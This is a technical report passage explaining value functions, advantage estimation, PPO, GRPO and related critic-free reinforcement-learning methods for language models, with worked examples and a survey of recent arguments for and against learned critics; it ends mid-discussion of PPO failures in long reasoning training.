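# Reinforcement learning for language models without a value function: what is lost, and whether a jointly trained verifier can replace it

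## What a value function does when a language model is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. The recipe that brought this method to chatbots also included a second network, the value function or critic, which predicted how likely a partly written answer was to score well. Many newer methods, above all GRPO (group relative policy optimization), leave that network out and compare the scores of several finished answers to the same question. This report examines what training loses without a value function, and whether a model that learns to check its own answers in the same run can make up for it.

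### Text as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) map these terms onto text in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The new state is the old text plus that token. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, is the language model. An episode is one complete response, which ends when the model emits a special end token or reaches a length limit.

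The transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A robot that pushes off with its left leg may slip, but when a language model picks the token "seven", that token is always the one added to the text.

In the usual set-up, the reward is 0 for every token except the last, which receives a single score for the whole response. This score, called the outcome reward, is often 1 if the final answer matches a reference and 0 if it does not. It is the only feedback, so a model that writes a 5,000-token response makes 5,000 decisions and receives one score for all of them.

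Textbooks also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ. Language model training nearly always sets γ to 1, which removes it from the formulas. Responses have finite length, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. As Yang and colleagues point out, a smaller γ would also shrink the final reward more for long answers than for short ones, which would favor short answers.

### The policy gradient

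The prompt is $x$, the tokens of the response are $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $h_t$ is the prompt followed by the tokens before $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, is trained to maximize the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$.

The obstacle is that the grader sits outside the model. Changing the weights does not change the score of any given answer, only how often the model writes that answer. An old identity from calculus gets around this: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. That turns the gradient of $J$ into an average over sampled responses, which anyone can estimate by sampling. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*,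 go through the algebra line by line and arrive at

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in weight space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The reward $R$ sets how far to move in that direction. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, samples responses and plugs them into this formula.

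The formula is correct on average but very noisy in any one batch. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct response raises the probability of every token in it, including any mistake the model later corrected, while a wrong response has no effect. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the noise gets worse as episodes get longer because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it. Working out which actions raised or lowered the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

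### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

The standard remedy for the noise is to replace $R$ with $R - b$, where the baseline $b$ is some reference level for the reward. It may look like tampering with the objective. It leaves the expected gradient alone, because at any fixed $h_t$ the extra term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \big] = b \sum_{y} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid h_t) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

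Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The proof requires $b$ to be the same whichever token comes next. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) explains that a baseline can therefore use the prompt, the text so far, and even outside information such as a reference answer, but not later tokens of the same response or the reward that response received.

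In a toy case, a baseline removes all the noise from the gradient estimate. Suppose a model makes one decision, gets it right half the time, and has one adjustable weight, the log-odds of the right choice. The true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, the estimate from one sample is 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure. With a baseline of 0.5, the estimate is exactly 0.25 after either outcome.

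However, the proof covers only the average of the estimates, not how widely they vary. If the same model succeeds 90% of the time and the baseline is 0.9, the estimates vary about eight times as widely as they would with no baseline, because a rare failure now causes a large jump. Expected reward is a good default baseline, but it isn't always the best one. Schulman and colleagues are careful to say only that weighting each action by how much better it does than the expected reward gives "almost the lowest possible variance".

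### Value, advantage and the critic

The expected reward from a given point on is what the term value means:

$$V^\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid h_t].$$

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, $V^\pi(h_t)$ is the chance that this policy, continuing from this partial response, ends up correct. The advantage of a token measures how much better or worse that token is than what the policy would do on average from the same place. The general definition is $A^\pi(h_t, y_t) = Q^\pi(h_t, y_t) - V^\pi(h_t)$, where $Q^\pi$ is the expected reward once the token $y_t$ is in place. Because appending a token is deterministic, $Q^\pi(h_t, y_t)$ is just the value of the longer text. So for every token but the last,

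$$A^\pi(h_t, y_t) = V^\pi(h_{t+1}) - V^\pi(h_t),$$

and for the last token it is $R - V^\pi(h_T)$. The advantage of a token is the change it makes to the chance of success.

Nobody can compute $V^\pi$ exactly, because that would require summing over every possible continuation. We can estimate it directly by stopping at $h_t$, letting the policy finish the response several times, and averaging the rewards. If seven of ten completions succeed, the estimate is 0.7. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) describes this Monte Carlo estimate as unbiased, but it takes a lot of compute because each point we want to evaluate in each response needs its own batch of continuations.

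A critic replaces the repeated sampling with a prediction. In language model training it is typically a copy of the language model with an output that gives a single number at each token instead of a distribution over words. The simplest way to train it, which Venkatraman and colleagues use, is to minimize the squared error between its prediction at every token and the reward that the response finally received:

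$$\mathcal{L}_V = \sum_t \big(V_\phi(h_t) - R\big)^2 .$$

The labels are crude, since every position in a response gets the same 1 or 0. But predicting the average label minimizes squared error, so with enough data from similar positions, the prediction should settle near the success rate.

### How PPO uses the critic

Critics came into use in language model training through proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between two phases. In the first, the current policy, frozen as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a batch of responses, and PPO uses the critic's predictions to turn their rewards into an advantage estimate $\hat{A}_t$ for each token. In the second, the optimizer makes several passes over the batch, updating both the policy and the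 critic. PPO then discards the batch and samples a new one.

Reusing a batch carries a risk. After the first few updates the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and further steps on stale data can push it a long way in a bad direction. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)$ and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\big].$$

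Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 when the model generated it. If its advantage is positive, raising that probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08. The minimum matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if a token with positive advantage has fallen to 0.07, clipping has no effect and the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

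In the 2017 experiments, clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82 across seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results show that clipping can work but are little guide to how large its effect is in a language model.

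The critic helps determine which tokens should become more or less likely, and clipping limits how far one batch can change their probabilities. The two are separate, so a method can keep clipping and drop the critic, as GRPO does.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train the early chatbots, PPO needs four models at once, which Shen and colleagues list as the policy, the critic, a reward model that scores complete responses, and a frozen reference copy of the policy. The reference copy is used to compute a small penalty at each token for deviating from the starting model, so rewards before the last token are not strictly zero. The arithmetic below ignores that penalty.

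### From values to advantages: GAE

Given a critic, there is more than one way to estimate an advantage. One can trust the critic and take the change in its prediction from one token to the next, or one can wait for the actual reward and subtract the critic's earlier prediction from it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the contribution of the 2015 paper by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, covers both and everything in between. It starts from the one-step change

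$$\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that token (zero until the last, then $R$) and the value after the end of the response counts as zero. The estimate is then a weighted sum of the changes from this token onward:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the first term remains, so the estimate depends on the critic's next prediction. Using a later prediction in place of a reward that has not yet arrived is called bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $\hat{A}_t = R - V(h_t)$, the actual reward with the critic's prediction as baseline.

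Suppose a model attempts an algebra problem in four steps and gets it wrong. For simplicity, each step counts as one action. The critic's predictions before the four steps are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, and the final reward is 0.

| Step | Value before the step | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the right equation | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.04 | −0.5 |
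| 2. Restates it | 0.7 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.7 |
| 3. Drops a minus sign | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.7 |
| 4. States the result | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the column for $\lambda = 0$, the good set-up gets positive credit, the restatement gets none, and the sign error gets nearly all the negative credit. The four numbers add up to −0.5, which is the reward of 0 minus the critic's initial prediction of 0.5, so the method has divided this prediction error among the steps.

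At $\lambda = 1$, credit assignment is much cruder. The good first step gets −0.5, and the harmless restatement gets the same −0.7 as the error. The last step gets only a small penalty because failure was already likely by then.

The credits in this column are still correct on average. If the critic is accurate, 70% of responses that begin with step 1 succeed. The step gets $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ in those responses and −0.5 in the other 30%, which averages to +0.2, the same credit that $\lambda = 0$ assigned from a single sample. But individual credits vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.46, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about twenty samples. A model will rarely write the same first step twenty times, so much of this averaging has to happen across different problems, through the weights they share.

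Any valid baseline, even a constant, gives the same average policy gradient. Venkatraman and colleagues describe value functions as a source of token-level credit, but all their experiments use $\lambda = 1$, where a critic improves credit only by reducing noise in the gradient estimate. A critic can separate the sign error from the restatement within one response only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

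That separation depends on the critic's accuracy. Suppose its prediction had wrongly fallen from 0.7 to 0.3 after the restatement. At $\lambda = 0$ the restatement would get −0.4 and the sign error only −0.2, and the same mistake would recur on similar passages. At $\lambda = 1$ the mistake would change one baseline but not the expected gradient. Schulman and colleagues regarded this kind of bias as worse than noise. More samples reduce noise, whereas a biased gradient can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

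Researchers still disagree about which $\lambda$ to use for language models. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low $\lambda$. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses $\lambda = 0$, which also allows updates before an answer is finished. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with GRPO on control tasks, short mathematics problems and long terminal sessions. They argue that the choice between the two depends on the batch size, the complexity of the task and how heavily the update relies on the critic.

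### Four things that are easy to confuse

Several kinds of model score a language model's output, and researchers do not name them consistently, so this section distinguishes four terms.

| Term | What it reads | What its score means |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A complete response | How good the response is; training uses the score as the reward |
| Value function | A partial response | The reward to expect if the current policy carries on from here |
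| Verifier of finished answers | A complete answer | Whether the answer is correct |
| Process-level verifier | An answer, step by step | Whether each step is correct, as well as the end |

A reward model is a model that supplies the reward during training. In RLHF, it usually learns from pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people preferred. On mathematics problems, a verifier that judges finished answers can supply the reward, and it can also sort or filter answers outside training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the term "outcome reward models" for both uses.

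Unlike the rest, a value function is specific to one policy and one partial response. Suppose every line of a half-finished proof is right but the remaining part is hard. A weak model might complete it one time in twenty and a strong one nine times in ten, so the same lines have a value of 0.05 for the weak model and 0.9 for the strong one. A plainly wrong step can also have a high value if the policy usually corrects that sort of mistake. Training doesn't change whether a given answer is correct, but the value changes with every update to the policy, so a critic has to track those changes.

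In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert warns against confusing an outcome reward model with a critic. The two are easy to confuse because an outcome reward model often has the same architecture as a critic and makes a prediction at every token. Lambert distinguishes them by their training. The outcome model learns offline from fixed labels, while the critic learns from the current policy's responses. This difference can be small when the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end. An outcome model trained at every token on answers a policy produced last month is in effect a value function for that earlier policy.

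Process-level verifiers have a similar problem, caused by their training labels. Human annotators can mark each step right or wrong, but their time is expensive, so many projects generate the labels by sampling continuations from some model and counting how many reach the right answer. A verifier trained on these labels is called a process reward model, but it learns the value function of a different policy, the sampling model. It estimates the chance that the sampling model will succeed from a given step, which, according to *SCAN* (2025), "differs significantly from the correctness of the current step".

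Value and correctness coincide at one point, the end of the response, if the reward is correctness. No tokens remain to be generated, so the expected reward is the actual reward, and a perfect critic and a perfect verifier would give the same number. A verifier trained only on finished answers is not guaranteed to match the critic on unfinished ones.

### The three jobs of a value function

A value function can be useful in three ways, and they ask for different kinds of accuracy.

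1. Baseline. During training, the value gives the reference level to subtract from the reward. Errors here can add noise to the gradient, but they do not change its average direction.
2. Credit within a response. With $\lambda$ below 1, changes in value from one token or step to the next help separate the moves that helped from the ones that hurt. This job depends on small differences between neighbouring predictions, and errors in them go straight into the update.
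3. Scoring or steering answers at test time. After training, a value function can rank finished answers, or pick out the partial ones most worth continuing.

The third job, guiding a search, is best known from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, which used a value network to guide their search through possible moves. *Trust the Critic More* suggests doing the same for text with beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most promising, or with an AlphaGo-style tree search. Only the order of the candidates matters when choosing among them, so a critic whose predictions were all 0.2 too high would choose as well as an accurate one.

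## The case for training without a value function

By 2023 some researchers were arguing that language model training would do better without a critic. They argued that a critic takes a lot of compute and is hard to train well, and that it is easy to sample many answers to the same question and compare their scores instead. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Cohere, states that "PPO is not the right tool for doing RL in RLHF".

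### What the critic costs

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a model with 7 billion parameters was trained using PPO, the critic and everything needed to train it took up 46% of GPU memory, while the reward model took 4%. The reward model only produces scores, but the critic is also being trained, which requires memory for its gradients, optimizer state and activations.

ReMax, which has no critic, ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO. It could train Llama-2-7B on 80-gigabyte GPUs without moving optimizer data off them, which PPO could not. It also removed at least four settings that PPO users have to tune, including GAE's λ and the critic's learning rate.

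The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave the same reason when it introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), explaining that the critic is usually about as large as the policy and so requires a lot of extra memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made GRPO famous, repeats the point. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), also has a section comparing GRPO with PPO.

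### Why its predictions are hard to trust

The DeepSeek researchers also doubted that the critic's predictions were good. If they were, saving computation would be a weak reason to drop the critic. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The R1 report adds that long chains of reasoning make this harder. One plausible reason is that a long response can contain a mistake that the model corrects two thousand tokens later, so the start of the response may be a poor guide to how it ends.

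The critic also begins training less prepared than the policy. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that the policy is already a capable language model when reinforcement learning begins, whereas the critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, which has never learned to predict how this policy's answers will turn out. Until the critic learns to do so, the policy's updates rely on poor estimates. *R-Search* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine while reasoning, found that GRPO learned faster than PPO and reached a higher reward on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It attributes the difference to this early instability but did not isolate the critic as the cause, so this is only a plausible reading of the training curves.

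DeepSeek's most direct evidence is a comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. PPO with λ at 0.95, the usual default, did considerably worse than GRPO. But this setting makes PPO rely heavily on its critic. The final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, in the credit for a token 100 places before the end, so the credit for nearly all of a long solution depends on the critic's predictions. The result shows that relying heavily on a bad critic does harm, but not that any use of a critic does.

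Ahmadian and colleagues separated the two questions, at least for short answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preference data and set λ to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 in turn. The reward fell with each reduction. The winning setting, λ = 1, still has a learned baseline, so this counts against bootstrapping only. For the baseline itself, the useful comparison is between that setting without PPO's clipping and plain REINFORCE, which subtracted a running average of all past rewards and had no critic at all. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answer beat a reference answer:

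| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Learned baseline, λ = 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| Running average, no critic | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Replacing the critic with a running average did not hurt performance. The gap to PPO is harder to interpret, because the PPO run may have gone wrong in a way that better tuning would have fixed. On the dialogue data, the PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO. All the training used a context of at most 512 tokens, far shorter than a modern reasoning trace.

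### Comparing answers to the same question

Training without a critic requires another source for the baseline. A running average over all prompts is crude because some questions are much harder than others. ReMax generates one extra answer by always taking the most probable next token, and uses that answer's reward as the baseline. This answer depends only on the prompt and the current weights, so the baseline is valid by the proof given earlier.

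RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the best method in the table above, samples $K$ answers and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. If the rewards are $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

GRPO compares each reward with the average $\bar R$ of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

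$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}.$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets this same advantage. GRPO then plugs it into PPO's clipped objective, averages over the tokens of each answer and over the answers in the group, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $C_{i,t}$ is the clipped term from PPO's objective for token $t$ of that answer, with $A_i$ in place of $\hat{A}_t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

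Strictly speaking, the group average breaks the rule for baselines, because it includes the reward of the very answer it judges. The damage is only a change of scale. Separating $R_i$ from the other rewards gives

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big),$$

so before the division by $s$, GRPO's advantage is exactly $(K-1)/K$ times RLOO's. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

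The division by $s$ does change what the model learns. As Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, note, variants such as Dr. GRPO leave it out and use $R_i - \bar R$ alone. Suppose the model gets eight tries at a problem:

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO, correct / wrong | RLOO, correct / wrong | Dr. GRPO, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 / −1 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
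| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1 / −0.14 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four correct answers, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. For RLOO, three of the other seven answers are also correct, so a correct answer's advantage is $1 - 3/7 = 0.57$. All three methods agree on the direction of the update. Between the first two rows, as the number of correct answers falls from four to one, GRPO's advantage for a correct answer grows by a factor of 2.65, while Dr. GRPO's grows by a factor of 1.75. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward with success rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when a problem is nearly always failed or nearly always solved, so dividing by it gives those problems extra weight.

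In a large group, GRPO divides the gradient of the success rate $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Zhou and colleagues credit Davis and Recht with proving that GRPO maximizes an arcsine transformation of the success rate instead of $p$ itself. Both functions rise with $p$, so a perfect policy is best under either, but they differ in how they trade progress on one problem against progress on another.

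The factor $1/T_i$ in the objective also has the side effect of penalizing long wrong answers less per token than short ones. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one of 1,000 tokens.

The last row of the table describes a limitation. When all the rewards in a group are the same, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing except the drift penalty. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time and each group has eight samples, all eight fail in 43% of groups. With 64 samples, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, that falls to about 0.1%. A critic would still produce a signal from eight failures. If it had predicted a 10% chance of success, each failure would have an advantage of −0.1.

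### One score for every step

Take the failed algebra solution from the previous section and put it in the group of eight with four correct answers. The critic's credit at λ = 0 separated its steps, but GRPO gives them all the same −1:

| Step | Critic, λ = 0 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the right equation | +0.2 | −1 |
| 2. Restates it | 0 | −1 |
| 3. Drops a minus sign | −0.6 | −1 |
| 4. States the result | −0.1 | −1 |

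The update makes the correct equation less likely by the same rule that makes the sign error less likely.

Sampling more answers partly corrects this. If 70% of answers that begin with the right equation succeed, that step gets +1 70% of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.4. Answers that contain the sign error succeed only 10% of the time, so the error averages −0.8. The method does distinguish good steps from bad ones, but only by comparing many answers.

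Parthasarathi and colleagues correctly object that the group average estimates the value only at the prompt, and is a biased estimate at every later token. After the model writes the right equation, for example, the true value is 0.7, but GRPO still compares the reward with 0.5. As with any valid baseline, this mismatch adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it. GRPO therefore needs more samples to make up for the lost precision at each token.

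On average, an accurate critic discourages wrong turns no more than uniform credit does, even when the model can recover from them. Suppose a reasoning model tries something that lowers its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. The critic gives that step −0.2 every time, including in answers where the model sees the mistake, backs up and succeeds. The group method instead gives every step in an answer the same credit. Before scaling, the wrong turn gets +0.5 in the 30% of answers that recover and −0.5 in the other 70%, which also averages −0.2. If critics do suppress useful exploration in practice, the cause has to be inaccurate predictions or the effects of training on small samples, not the principle of assigning credit by value.

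### Why such a crude signal may be enough

The method works in practice. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 144,000 math questions, raising its accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists GRPO as the training method for DeepSeek's later model R1 and for several open models that followed within months, including Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, Light-R1-14B and DeepScaleR-1.5B. Shen and colleagues call GRPO a turning point for training models to reason.

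This should be surprising, because a single score at the end of a long episode is very noisy. Why would that noise be less of a problem for language models?

One argument for training without a value function is that language models are already capable when reinforcement learning begins. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that REINFORCE got its reputation for being too noisy from experiments that started with random or weak policies. A pretrained model, by contrast, puts nearly all its probability at each step on a handful of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. In their runs, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results, so the large updates that PPO guards against were rare.

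*DeepSeekMath* reports that after GRPO training, the most common answer among $K$ samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the $K$ was right did not improve. The paper concludes that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, and did not add fundamental ability. A single score per answer might well be enough to sort existing answers into better and worse, though learning to do something new could need more than that.

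Language models are also unusually well suited to training without a value function. Li and colleagues list three properties that PPO does not exploit: a complete response is quick to generate, the chosen token determines the next state, and the reward covers the whole response. The first two make group comparison possible. A language model can start from the same prompt as many times as the budget allows, whereas a robot cannot return to exactly the same position for 64 attempts.

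RLOO's gradient is also free of the bias that bootstrapping brings in. If the critic is poor, paying for noise is the better deal.

Two papers from 2026 go further and argue that training without a critic contains information about value after all.

Zhou and colleagues start from a simple rearrangement. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the group's gradient is an average over all pairs of answers, where each pair contributes

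$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla\log\pi(Y_i) - \nabla\log\pi(Y_j)\big)(R_i - R_j).$$

Here $\log\pi(Y_i)$ is the log-probability of the whole answer $Y_i$. If both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong, the pair contributes nothing to the update. If one is right and the other wrong, the update makes the right one more likely and the wrong one less likely. Our group of eight contains 28 pairs, and 16 of them contribute to the update. Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic and have studied its errors since the 1940s.

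Their theory splits the mean squared error of the gradient into two parts. The first is the error of a hypothetical oracle method that uses the true value of the prompt, which shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the group size. The second is the error added by estimating that value from the group, which shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. Because the second part shrinks faster, the group average soon does nearly as well as the true value as $K$ grows. For example, the leave-one-out baseline makes the average squared advantage larger than the true value would by a fraction of $1/(K-1)$, which is 14% for a group of 8 and under 2% for a group of 64.

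Zhou and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better in large groups. A token-level critic falls outside this result because it also depends on the response so far. The oracle accounts for how hard the prompt is, but it can't detect, for example, that the third step of a particular answer was the mistake. The theorem therefore covers only the first of the critic's three jobs, and only at the start of the response.

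*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), the second paper, does address credit within a response. It objects that the U-statistic account is specific to GRPO, while PPO and even REINFORCE also do unexpectedly well on language models. It looks for an explanation in backpropagation, which computes the gradient by working backward through the network. In a transformer, each position reads from earlier ones through attention, so the backward pass carries a signal from late tokens to the internal states at earlier positions. The paper hypothesizes that this signal approximates the value gradient, the direction in which a small change to an internal state would raise the expected reward. If so, training without a separate value function would still use information about value.

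The argument has two steps. The first replaces the discrete choice of tokens with a smooth one plus random noise. In that idealized model, the correspondence is exact on average. The second step returns to real transformers, where the choice of a token interrupts the backward pass and removes one route for the signal. The signal lost at each token is at most a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|V|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution (how undecided the model is) and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A pretrained model is nearly certain about most tokens, so the loss should usually be small.

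One test used 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. Each checkpoint was trained to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. Its predicted gain from 10 to 30 steps of GRPO was an estimate of its value-gradient signal multiplied by a measure of how much room it had to improve. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was about 0.60.

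I would not put much weight on this yet, and the paper describes its set-up as partly toy-like. The answer to the copying task is a single token, so there are no steps to divide the credit among. The reward was the probability of the right label, which varies smoothly with the weights, unlike the verdict on a finished proof. There is also a conceptual gap, because in GRPO the signal that flows backward from every token of a failed answer starts with the same −1. Attention can carry that number to the places that influenced later tokens, but this does not identify which of those tokens caused the failure.

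### The price its supporters accept

The most obvious drawback is more sampling. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that RLOO takes longer to generate its data. The Kempner Institute's *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, which proposes a competing method, lists the compute and memory needed for several answers per prompt as an obstacle to training on long reasoning. The extra answers therefore offset part of what the method saves by not training a critic.

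Those answers also reduce the variety of problems a trainer can cover. With a budget of 1,024 responses, a trainer can cover 128 problems with groups of 8, but only 16 with groups of 64. Zhou and colleagues show that at a fixed budget, larger groups improve the baseline but increase the error from seeing too few problems, so the best group size is between the extremes. In their analysis, that size depends on the data and the model but not on how long training lasts, so a trainer can find it in a short run and use it in longer ones.

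Using a group average also causes delays, because the average can't be computed until the last answer in the group is finished. If seven answers take 2,000 tokens and the eighth takes 30,000, the advantages for the first seven can't be computed until the eighth is done. Ordinary PPO implementations tend to wait for a full batch too, but a critic makes it possible to update from an unfinished response.

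The remaining drawback is the lack of credit assignment within a response, and DeepSeek's own first experiments suggest that it matters. *DeepSeekMath* also reports results for GRPO with a process reward model, which scored each step. Each token received the sum of the normalized scores from the steps that followed. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this did better than a single score per answer on both of the paper's benchmarks. Another method, VinePPO, also works without a critic. It estimates the value at intermediate points by sampling fresh continuations from each, which takes much more compute.

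How much harm uniform credit does probably depends on the length of the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls it a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. A grade-school problem takes about 500 tokens. R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and agents fixing software bugs in one set-up took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and then fails, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the bad call.

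The other reasons for optimism are also weaker for agents. A web page may change between two attempts, and a tool may return a different result, so the model's choice no longer fully determines the next state. Restarting from the same point can mean restoring a whole computing environment instead of just resubmitting a prompt. Sampling a group of attempts then takes more resources, while each attempt provides less information about which action mattered.

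## The case for repairing the learned critic

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, predicted that value functions would return to language model training. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before its solution gets a grade, and that it learns nothing until then. A value function "lets you short-circuit the wait until the very end". A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach and finds it unpromising could learn right then not to choose it next time.

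Patel raised DeepSeek's objection that the value of a half-finished answer may be too hard to learn. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He offered no experiment, and he said training can achieve the same things without a value function, "just more slowly".

The short-circuit he describes is bootstrapping, which requires a λ below 1 and a critic accurate enough to rely on. During 2025 and 2026, several research groups worked on making critics more accurate. They argue that the PPO runs that gave critics a poor reputation had specific, fixable faults.

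### A bad start and a fading reward

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) examines one such failure at ByteDance. When the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics using PPO's usual settings, its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule that checked only the final answer and did not favor shorter responses, so the pressure to shorten them had to come from the advantages.

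Yuan and colleagues traced the shrinking responses first to the critic's starting weights, which came from a reward model. A reward model learns to score a response only at its last token, and it tends to give unfinished text a low score. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore rise through the response simply because the text is becoming more complete. If they rise from 0.2 to 0.6, the tokens along the way get credit for the increase even if they did nothing to improve the response. Yuan and colleagues found that this bias was largest for the earliest tokens, so training favored those over later ones and the responses became shorter.

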